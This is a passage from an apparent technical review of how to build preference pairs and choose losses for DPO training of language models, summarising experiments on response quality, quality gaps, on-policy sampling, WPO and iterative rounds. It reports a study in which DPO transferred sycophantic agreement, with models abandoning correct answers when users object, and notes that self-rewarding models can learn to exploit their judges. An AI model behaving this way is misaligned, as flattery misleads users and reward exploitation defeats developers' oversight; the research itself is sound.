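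A further experiment separated the effect of y⁺'s reward from the effect of the gap. With the average gap held near 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the average reward of y⁺ from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 percentage points to the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. With gaps near 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1. When the preferred responses were identical, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Each point of reward in y⁺ therefore added between 2.3 and 4.0 percentage points of win rate, and each point of gap added between 0.3 and 0.9.

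### How far the two results agree

Under Pan and colleagues' formula, a model can become better than the preferred responses it is trained on. The table below shows an example with β = 1, where the reference model gives good answers 40% of the time and the preferred responses are good only 30% of the time.

| Answer | Reference | Preferred | Result if y⁻ comes from the reference | Weaker source of y⁻ | Result with the weaker source |
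|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Fair | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

When the reference model writes y⁻, the trained model merely copies the weaker preferred responses. The limit that Pan and colleagues describe applies to this case. When y⁻ comes from an even weaker source, the share of good answers rises to 70%, because they are three times as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones. The experiments of Geng and colleagues resemble this second case. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but the Tülu model reached 36.1 after training on pairs with Qwen's answers as y⁺.

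Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO step cannot change the likelihood of a good response that is missing from the data. The proof assumes that the likelihood of each response can be adjusted separately, but in the bold-section test the model learned to write 81 sections although no training response had more than three.

Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the studies testing different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of y⁺ matters while it is below the starting model's level. The lower tiers in Pan and colleagues' study may fall in that range, because UltraFeedback contains many answers from older, weaker models. This is a guess, since Pan and colleagues do not report how the starting model's own answers score on their reward scale. Their quality gaps may also have been mostly beyond the plateau, but we can't convert them to GPT-4o's five-point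 scale to check.

The measured benefit of better preferred responses also depends on the benchmark. In the large-gap comparison, they added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code, so a benefit confined to conversational quality would show up less in their results.

### Choosing from many samples

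When a model writes many responses to each prompt, a developer can choose how good the two responses in a pair are and how much they differ. Developers usually sample about five responses, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 and found that this way of pairing did not reliably improve the model. Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct steadily declined as the number of samples increased.

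The cause appears to be y⁻. Let μ be the mean reward of the samples for one prompt and σ their standard deviation. Xiao and colleagues picked responses at seven points in the reward distribution, built all 21 possible kinds of pair and trained four models on each kind. The models labelled "base" had gone through SFT but no other post-training. When y⁺ was the highest-reward response, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

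| Position of y⁻ | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

A rejected response near μ − 2σ worked best for all four models. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 questions, so differences of a point or so mean little, but using the very worst response instead lowered Llama instruct's score by five points. Pairs with the very worst response also produced the lowest training loss, which led Xiao and colleagues to suspect overfitting. The model may easily recognise an extreme outlier without learning much about its usual mistakes. Pairs with a very small gap also did badly, and their training loss barely fell.

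The same grid allows a direct comparison of quality and gap.

| y⁺ | y⁻ | Gap | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | μ − 2σ | 2σ | 14.3 | 38.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| μ + σ | μ − σ | 2σ | 17.5 | 43.7 | 13.7 | 29.6 |
| μ + 2σ | μ | 2σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| μ + 2σ | μ + σ | 1σ | 15.9 | 34.6 | 11.2 | 21.9 |
| μ + 2σ | μ − σ | 3σ | 18.9 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 |
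| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 4σ | 19.5 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 32.6 |

Each improvement in y⁺ helped three of the four models when the gap was fixed at 2σ, which supports Pan and colleagues. The same three models gained much more from widening the gap from 1σ to 2σ than from widening it further when y⁺ was fixed at μ + 2σ, which supports the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. Mistral instruct kept improving as the gap widened up to 4σ. These results suggest that the gap must first be large enough, after which the quality of y⁺ matters more, at least for conversational answers.

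Finding a response near μ − 2σ requires many samples, so Xiao and colleagues suggest using the worst of five random samples as y⁻ and the best of all the samples as y⁺. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7σ below. The rule therefore avoids the extreme tail but doesn't closely reproduce μ − 2σ. Performance under this rule mostly rose with the number of samples, but the gain may not justify the extra sampling. For Llama instruct, 400 samples gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 48.2% in earlier published work with five.

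### Gaps within individual pairs

The gap between two models is an average, and the gap between their responses can vary widely from pair to pair. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of gap by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. Pairing solutions from a 7B and a 3B model, without checking the answers, helped about as much as pairing correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, as Geng and colleagues would predict.

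Using stronger models for y⁺ while keeping the 3B model for y⁻ hardly changed the results in mathematics, but steadily improved those in science and code. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider gap between the two responses, although the quality of y⁺ rose too. They also had a judge model score each solution on five aspects of reasoning. On hard mathematics, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one aspect came within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500. The most useful aspect was how well each step followed from the one before.

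Whether the final answer was correct mattered less than expected. Lee and colleagues used solutions from a single 4B model to try all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers for the preferred and rejected responses. The trained models scored between 71.9% and 73.0% in mathematics, against about 71.1% before training. Training the model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse raised the score. Some of the gain therefore came from something other than the correctness label.

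Checking final answers can also fail to show which response is better in most pairs. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), exact comparison with the reference answers ranked one response above the other in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. In most of the remaining pairs, both responses were wrong. Training Qwen3-8B on one set of pairs, which preferred a 7B search model's responses to those of the 3B model from the same family, lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

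### What separates the open preference datasets

Developers often start from public pairs instead of generating their own. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained models on five public datasets with the same settings and compared their average scores on 14 benchmarks. Two of the models had gone through the same SFT.

| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
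|---|---|---|
| None | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO (a dataset) | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

An independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs in every original dataset except the code one. The reward gaps in HelpSteer clustered around zero, and training on that dataset raised the averages by less than half a point. HelpSteer's small size may also have contributed to this weak result.

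Djuhera and colleagues selected UltraMix from all five sources. They first kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a y⁺ that the reward model scored above both y⁻ and a source-specific minimum. They also removed duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs, which beat the Tülu 3 data by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. They then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 that mainly covered information-seeking and reasoning. These additions brought another 1.9 and 1.6 points.

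So the mix of tasks contributed more than the initial quality filter. UltraMix, with 30% fewer pairs, also beat the Tülu 3 data on six other models. However, Djuhera and colleagues revised the selection after seeing benchmark results and then evaluated it on the same benchmarks, so the advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

### When the responses differ in the wrong way

DPO can amplify any consistent difference between y⁺ and y⁻, including differences in length, formatting or manner. The risk is greatest when one model writes every y⁺ and another writes every y⁻. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single yes-or-no feature can then identify the preferred response:

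accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p⁺ − p⁻|

The two probabilities are how often each model's responses have the feature. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify y⁺ with 75% accuracy. More data from the same two models does not reduce this accuracy. A feature can also predict the label within each subject but not on average across the whole dataset, for example if it favours y⁺ in mathematics and y⁻ in coding.

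The two responses can differ greatly in length and formatting. In pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, y⁺ was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset where a judge ranked responses from many models. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias, but on mathematics problems a simple classifier that saw only formatting could still tell y⁺ from y⁻ fairly well. For another pair of models, the classifier separated y⁺ from y⁻ perfectly.

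Curci and colleagues found that such pairs also trained worse models. On OLMo-2-1B, the judge-ranked data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. The models learned to separate y⁺ from y⁻ more accurately on single-pair data, but their answers did not improve. This fits the idea that they learned style instead of quality, though Curci and colleagues did not test it by removing the stylistic differences. Their result conflicts with the success of Geng and colleagues on OLMo-2-7B. The two groups used different students and generators, and neither group explains the conflict.

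Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested, but the averages remained well below those from the judge-ranked data. Using more models helps because the same model can write y⁺ in one pair and y⁻ in another, but it cannot remove a bias that holds across all the models, such as stronger models writing longer answers.

DPO can pass on differences between the models that wrote the two responses, even when those differences aren't visible in the text. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7B Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. In about half of the DPO data, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one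 from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

The pairs contained no clear examples of the behaviour, and y⁺ agreed with the user no more often than y⁻ did. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than imitating one of them. Across 15 pairs of generating models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of the behaviour explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This matches Pan and colleagues' formula, in which DPO favours whatever the source of y⁺ does more often than the source of y⁻.

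Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour hardly changed it. Training on 75,000 random pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Pairs that a GPT judge chose from a pool of 23 models caused a smaller increase. The evidence covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual question, but it shows that reading the pairs is not a sufficient check.

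### A procedure for building pairs

1. Score a sample of the starting model's own answers with the judge or reward model that will score the candidates. Choose preferred responses that are at least as good as those answers on average, and better if conversational quality is the aim.

2. Make the gap clear but not extreme. With many samples per prompt, use the best as y⁺ and the worst of five random ones as y⁻. With separate generators, look for an average gap of at least half a point on a five-point scale, and be wary of pairing two models that are both much stronger than the one in training.

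3. Use several generators, and let each write both preferred and rejected responses. Combining sources can also help. The developers of *Olmo 3* found that judge-ranked pairs and pairs labelled by model size brought complementary gains.

4. Check the labels with a second reward model and drop pairs on which it disagrees. Then compare the mix of tasks before and after, since filters can remove most of the examples of a useful skill.

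5. Train a simple classifier to identify y⁺ from length and formatting alone, separately for each type of task. If it does much better than chance, rebalance the data, for example by selecting pairs so that y⁺ is the longer response about half the time. Judge length control by the final model where possible. In Olmo 3 it cost some performance immediately after DPO but led to a better model after RL. Length normalisation in the loss does not remove differences in formatting.

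6. Test the generators themselves for unwanted behaviour, such as giving in to mistaken users. If the source of y⁺ shows it much more often than the source of y⁻, change the generators, because removing individual pairs may not help.

7. Start with a few thousand pairs that have large gaps, then increase the number while tracking results on held-out tasks. Run a small control with the labels reversed. If it improves the model as much as the original labels do, the gain does not come from the intended preference.

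## Whose responses to put in the pairs

How training changes the probabilities of two responses depends on both their quality and how likely the model is to produce them before training. That initial likelihood depends on where the responses came from. Developers can take responses from the model they are about to train, from other models or from people, and can combine these sources within a pair.

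### How the source sets the starting probabilities

A model's own samples are mostly responses to which it assigns relatively high probability. Suppose a model assigns an average log-probability of −0.5 per token to its own 200-token answers, and −1.2 per token to another model's answers of the same length. Before DPO, the total log-probabilities of the two kinds of answer are about −100 and −240. If DPO raises the log-probability of one of the other model's answers by 20, that answer is still e¹²⁰ times less likely than a typical sample. Training on it can still help, because its good features may carry over to answers the model does write.

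A softmax gives every response some probability, and every pair starts with an implicit reward of zero and a weight of β/2, so even a preferred response that the reference model is very unlikely to write contributes a gradient at the start of training. *P²-DPO* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that a response the reference model would never write has an infinite implicit reward, which reduces the pair's weight to zero and leaves no usable gradient. But an unlikely response does need a large reward lead to catch up with a likely one. The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so a response whose log-probability starts 140 below another's needs a lead of 140β. With β = 0.1 that lead is 14, which means a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the other response less than once in a million comparisons.

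An unlikely y⁻ is a problem because of the squeezing effect. Ren points out that a y⁻ that the model wrote is more likely to lie where the model is already confident, so pushing it down causes less squeezing. He suggests that this is why on-policy DPO often does better. Equal pushes on random samples from the model would also cancel out on average, so when a judge picks the worse of two samples, only the judge's preference has a net effect.

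The source of the responses also affects whether their likelihoods rise or fall. If the model wrote both responses, their average log-probability has to fall. The log-probability of a y⁺ from elsewhere can rise further, and it did rise in the mathematics runs by Yan and colleagues.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of its own samples, and the log-probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻ both fell. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses, the log-probability of y⁺ rose and that of y⁻ fell. They attribute the rise to the larger model and the greater difference between the responses, but the two runs differ in too many ways to separate these causes. Training on UltraFeedback doesn't always make y⁺ more likely, since Yang and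 colleagues found that both responses became less likely on held-out pairs from it. In a small simulated task with pairs sampled from the starting model, y⁺ became more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many.

None of these experiments isolates human-written text. Such text is off-policy, like text from other models, and it tends to contain more surprising word choices, so its starting log-probability is usually low. Pairs often use a human answer as y⁺ and the model's own sample as y⁻. Pan and colleagues showed that training on such pairs behaves much like SFT on y⁺.

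Always preferring the dataset's answer to the model's own can also make the model worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SPIN, a method that does this, in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their dataset mixed answers from people and from other models. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 8.7% to 5.6% after one round and was 7.1% after two. SPIN doesn't check which answer is better, so some of its labels may be wrong.

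### Fresh samples and a push on bad responses

To find out which parts of preference training matter, Tajwar and colleagues varied how recently the current model had written the training responses. Separately, they varied whether the loss lowered the likelihood of bad responses or only raised the likelihood of good ones.

Their simplest task was a simulation in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward is known. The best responses were unlikely under the starting model in one version and likely in the other. They then trained language models to write answers of a certain length. The true reward was still known, but the model had to learn it from preferences.

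| Task | What earns reward | Effect of fresher samples | DPO compared with SFT on y⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Short answers, which the model seldom writes | Better | Much better |
| Mode Length | Answers near the average length | Little difference | Similar |
| Skew Length | Short answers, with most training responses cut short | Better, by a wider gap | Much better |

One study varied how fresh the responses were by having the model write between 64 and 256 of them before training on any, while keeping each update at 64. With 256, the later updates used responses written before the model had changed. A reward model fitted to the original preferences scored the responses, so fresh ones added no new human judgements. They still helped, provided the best answers were far from what the model usually wrote. Some reuse of each response did no harm, as PPO did about as well with eight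 passes over each batch as with one.

The full-scale tests showed the same pattern. With two online methods, the Pythia model reached a higher reward when trained on fresher samples. DPO also improved both Pythia and Mistral-7B more than SFT on the preferred responses did.

The proposed explanation is that the losses spread probability differently. SFT on good responses spreads it over all of them, which is slow if they are numerous and unlikely. Online RL can concentrate it on a few. Pushing down y⁻ has a similar effect, because squeezing moves probability to outputs that are already likely, which is useful if those outputs are good. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, with suitable pairs, the push widens the gap between y⁺ and y⁻. It also makes y⁺ more likely than it would be after training without the push, but only if the inner product of the two responses' gradients is zero or less. In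 fine-tuning, it is typically positive.

The two ingredients worked best together. For each prompt, the current model wrote several responses, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. On the Min Length and Skew Length tasks, this method learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better result than either offline DPO or PPO. On Mode Length, all methods did about equally well.

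Sampling new pairs from the current model and pushing down the worse response work well together. Suppose the best answers are 20 tokens long and the model usually writes 200. Fixed pairs might compare answers of 150 and 250 tokens, which are no longer close to what the model writes once it has learned to write about 100. New pairs would compare 80 with 120 at that point, and later 30 with 50. The push then quickly moves probability away from the worse response in each pair.

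### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the best source of pairs depends on the model. They trained three models for two rounds, choosing the source separately for each round. The static pairs were UltraFeedback responses from other models. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

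| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static | Static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained about three times as much from on-policy pairs (9.5 points) as from static pairs (3.1). Zephyr gained less than half as much from on-policy pairs (5.6 points) as from static pairs (12.7). But after a round of training on static pairs, on-policy pairs were four times as effective for Zephyr as further static pairs.

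Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model has learned little about what the judge rewards and seldom writes a good answer, so it needs diverse examples. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it can already produce good answers and benefits most from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after training on static pairs, and Phi-2 never reached it.

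To test whether diversity and quality were responsible, and not just the source of the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were off-policy for Zephyr. The Llama pairs were better than the static pairs but less diverse, meaning that the two responses in a pair had similar log-probabilities. Training on the Llama pairs at the start added 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own samples. After a round of training on static pairs, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more static pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples.

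Better responses helped more in the second stage, and Zephyr's own samples helped even more. The evidence for diversity is weaker. UltraFeedback pairs often combine a strong model's response with a weak model's, so they probably have a larger quality gap, which the experiment did not control for. A weak model may benefit more from a clear gap than from diversity.

The method for finding the boundary between stages is simple. For each of 2,000 prompts, take two responses from the current model and two from the static dataset, and have the preference model judge all four cross-comparisons. If the static responses win more often, the model is in the first stage and should train on them. If its own responses win more often, it should train on those. The share of wins for the model's own responses was 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2 before training, and it rose to 0.66 for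 Zephyr after a static round. (The caption in the paper defines the score as the static share, but only the opposite reading fits the algorithm and the results.)

With two further models, this rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though several of those were differences of about a point between models with very low win rates. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own samples, which scored 0.58 even though static pairs then added 8.5 points and its own pairs added only 5.5. A GPT-4 judge with length control preferred Zephyr's answers to the static preferred ones only 46% of the time, so the rule can fail if the preference model scores the current model's answers too highly. Because the rule compares quality and ignores diversity, its success suggests that the relative quality of the two sources explains much of the pattern.

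Tajwar and colleagues found fresh samples most useful when good answers were unlikely. Sun and colleagues seem to contradict this, but the two studies compared fresh samples with different alternatives. On AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues compared them with older samples from the same model, while Sun and colleagues compared them with responses from other, often stronger models. A weak model does better with its latest samples than with its old ones, and may do better still with another model's responses.

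### Reweighting pairs from other models

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, tried to get some of the benefit of on-policy data without sampling. If we drew pairs of responses from the current model indefinitely and kept only those that were also in the labelled dataset, each stored pair would appear in proportion to π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x). Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) therefore multiplies the DPO loss of each pair by a weight for y⁺ and a weight for y⁻, both computed from the current model and treated as constants in the gradient.

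The raw probabilities are far too small and variable to use, so WPO averages over tokens:

w(x,y) = exp( (1/T) · Σₜ log [ π(yₜ|x,y₍<t₎) / Σᵥ π(v|x,y₍<t₎)² ] )

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and is the expected probability of a token sampled at that position. Dividing by it stops prompts from getting larger weights just because the model is confident on them. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.8, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the sum is 0.664, so the most likely token contributes a ratio of 1.2 and the least likely 0.015. A response that resembles the model's own samples gets a weight near 1, and a response full of unlikely tokens gets a much smaller weight. This should also limit squeezing, since the weight of a pair shrinks as y⁻ becomes less likely.

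Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback pairs and on a hybrid dataset. For each prompt in the hybrid dataset, the starting model wrote five responses and GPT-4-turbo wrote one. The figures are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs | Loss | Mistral-7B (SFT) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| Other models | DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| Other models | WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
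| Hybrid | DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Hybrid | WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

Changing the data helped far more than changing the pairs' weights. Some of the gain from hybrid data may reflect GPT-4-turbo's preferences, because it generated some of the responses, scored all of them and supplied the benchmark's comparison answers. With WPO, purely on-policy pairs beat UltraFeedback for Llama-3 but did slightly worse for Mistral, the same split that Sun and colleagues later found. Zhou and colleagues also attribute Mistral's result to the poor quality of the weaker model's samples.

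The gains did not extend to mathematics. Llama-3's score on the GSM8K problems fell from 75.8 to 66.7 after WPO on the hybrid data, but only to 75.1 after DPO on the same data.

Weighting by y⁻ alone worked about as well as full WPO, which weights by both responses. Weighting by y⁺ alone was worse than full WPO and usually worse than plain DPO. It therefore seems more important for y⁻ than for y⁺ to resemble the model's own output, as the squeezing account would predict. A small share of the model's own samples may be enough. Pan and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 by mixing a 10% share into a dataset with good preferred responses. A 20% share did no better, and the gain was only about two points when the preferred responses were poor.

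### Repeated rounds of sampling and training

Samples go out of date as the model changes, so iterative DPO collects new ones each round. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a judge labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The updated model then writes responses to the next batch. Each round is ordinary offline training, though the process as a whole is online.

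Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theory of why this helps. It centres on coverage, which is how well samples from one model reveal the differences that matter under the optimal model. The number C is large when the starting model covers the optimum badly. To reduce the error to ε, any method that uses only samples from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² pairs in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about C · log(1/ε). With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, on-policy DPO needs 4,600 pairs, compared with ten million for a method that samples only from the starting model.

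The difference arises because the first batch, if large enough, moves the model closer to the optimum. The model's next samples are then more informative, so the next step is more accurate. The proof assumes a simple model class, preferences that follow Bradley-Terry exactly and a judge that always labels according to them. It also requires each batch to exceed a size that depends on C, so a model that almost never writes a good answer gains little from small batches, which fits the results for Phi-2.

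Kim and colleagues kept the original reference model throughout, so every round has the same optimum. Sun and colleagues made each round's starting model the new reference, which lets the model move further from the original with each round. If every round reached its optimum, two rounds would give π_ref · exp(2r/β), up to a constant, the same as one round with half the β. In the earlier example with three responses, this raises the probability of response C from 0.53 to 0.80. Some of the benefit of extra rounds may therefore come from a weaker penalty rather than better data.

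Errors in the judge also add up. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes self-rewarding methods, in which the model judges its own responses. If its judging does not improve along with its writing, the feedback stops being useful and the model learns to exploit it. Judges also tend to favour long answers. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, two on-policy rounds made Llama-3's answers 29% longer, and a static round followed by an on-policy one tripled the length of Zephyr's. When Llama-3 was trained with another loss, SLiC-HF, its win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 in the second round of that same sequence, which is a good reason to keep the previous checkpoint.

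### When the two samples are nearly the same

Two samples from one model can be almost identical, particularly at a low sampling temperature or late in training. The gradients for y⁺ and y⁻ then nearly cancel. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the two responses became more alike with each round, and the difference between their scores shrank ninefold. They also prove that the difference between the two gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the responses' internal representations, so learning slows to a stop as that distance goes to zero.

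Pairing similar responses can cause worse problems than weak learning. A small reward difference makes the label unreliable. With a difference of 0.1, a Bradley-Terry judge picks the better response only 52.5% of the time. And if the responses differ in only a few tokens, training can make the preferred response, y⁺, less likely.

The paper's remedy is to take y⁻ from the initial model. The current and initial models each write seven responses, and the lowest-scoring one becomes y⁻. A first run of DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, whose best response replaces y⁺ if it scores higher. Two such rounds gave a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for four ordinary rounds using similar compute. However, the initial model's responses become less likely as training goes on, which brings back the risk of squeezing. Simpler measures are to draw more samples per prompt,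 raise the temperature and drop pairs whose scores are too close.

### Choosing for a given model

Stored pairs from other models take the least work because a developer can reuse them for every new model. Using WPO on them adds almost no compute, since training already calculates the probabilities it needs. Human answers cost the most per response. A model's own samples have to be generated and judged again for each model and each round. Sun and colleagues estimate that their boundary test on 2,000 prompts takes 3.2% of the compute of one epoch of DPO. At that rate, sampling two responses for all 61,135 training prompts would take about as much compute as the epoch, and a large judge or more samples per prompt would add to that.

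The boundary test is therefore a sensible first step. The judge should control for length, and the test should compare the model's samples with the preferred stored responses as well as with all stored responses.

If the model's samples clearly lose, it is better to start with stored pairs from stronger models and repeat the test afterwards. Zephyr reached 33.3 with this order and 19.2 after two rounds on its own samples. If the samples win, as they did for Llama-3, it is better to use them from the start, with enough per prompt to give a clear difference in quality. When the result is close, or the budget allows only a little sampling, the pairs should mix the two sources, using the best stored responses as y⁺ and taking some of the y⁻ from the model. Where sampling is impossible, WPO is worth trying on the stored pairs, with a check on mathematics and other skills that the preference data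 do not cover.

More rounds make sense while a judge that did not label the pairs still finds an improvement at equal length.

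## Choosing the loss and its settings

DPO pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down with equal weight, and it does not limit how far either moves. Researchers have proposed dozens of other losses, many meant to stop y⁺ from becoming less likely. Most keep DPO's basic form but change how strongly training acts on each response, or when it stops.

### The balance between the pull and the push

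Any loss computed from the two log-probabilities moves the model along the same two directions, as Chen and colleagues show. Each step changes the parameters by the learning rate times

d⁺ · g⁺ − d⁻ · g⁻

where g⁺ and g⁻ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The choice of loss affects only d⁺, the weight of the pull on y⁺, and d⁻, the weight of the push on y⁻. Under DPO the two weights are always equal.

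Let ρ be the cosine between the gradients and R the norm of g⁻ divided by that of g⁺. If ρ is positive, the first-order calculation used earlier for DPO shows that y⁺ does not fall and y⁻ does not rise when

ρ · R ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ R/ρ

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, the push also lowers the likelihood of y⁺, so both responses become less likely. Above it, the pull also raises the likelihood of y⁻, so both become more likely. Under DPO, whose ratio is 1, the band predicts the following for the three earlier cases.

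| Norm of g⁺ | Norm of g⁻ | Cosine | Band | Result under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 5 | y⁺ rises, y⁻ falls |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 to 2.5 | Both fall |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.63 | Both rise |

The upper limit is 1/ρ² times the lower one. With a cosine of 0.4, the limits differ by a factor of 6.25, but with a cosine of 0.95 they differ by a factor of only 1.11, so only a narrow range of ratios works for two very similar responses. If the cosine is zero or negative, every positive ratio works.

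The test covers one small step on one pair, and a ratio that suits one pair may not suit another. In the experiments, though, the ratio's position relative to the band usually matched how the likelihoods changed. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO often lowered the likelihood of both responses. With contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term, the ratio often went above the band and both likelihoods rose.

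### Losses that hold the preferred response up

DPO-Positive, the remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty from the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the loss in this form:

−log σ(β · [m − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁺|x))])

The penalty applies only while y⁺ is less likely than it was under the reference model. The ratio of pull to push is then 1 + λ, and otherwise it is 1, as in DPO. The loss therefore discourages y⁺ from falling below its reference likelihood but adds no extra incentive to rise above it. Because the penalty depends on the likelihood of the whole response, some tokens of y⁺ can still lose probability if others gain.

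*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) introduces a second method abbreviated DPOP, direct preference optimisation with penalisation. It adds a third response to each pair, the reference model's greedy answer. While the model gives y⁻ a higher probability than y⁺, the loss also lowers the probability of this greedy answer, and does so more strongly when the gap is larger. Squeezed probability is likely to move to greedy answers, so the penalty might counter squeezing, but Sun reports benchmark scores and no log-probabilities.

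The simplest way to support y⁺ is to add an SFT term to DPO:

−log σ(β · m) − α · log π_θ(y⁺|x)

An added SFT term with weight α increases the pull on y⁺ by α and leaves the direct push on y⁻ unchanged. The DPO weight shrinks during training while α stays fixed, so the ratio of pull to push grows. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the ratio is 2 at the start and 5.2 once the margin reaches 20. Late in training the loss is close to plain SFT, which can raise the likelihood of y⁻ along with that of y⁺, as CPO did.

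Adding an SFT term to a preference loss is an idea about as old as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a method from the same period that combines a ranking loss with SFT on either a human-quality example or the model's best-ranked answer. Razin and colleagues also tried an SFT term when DPO had made models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

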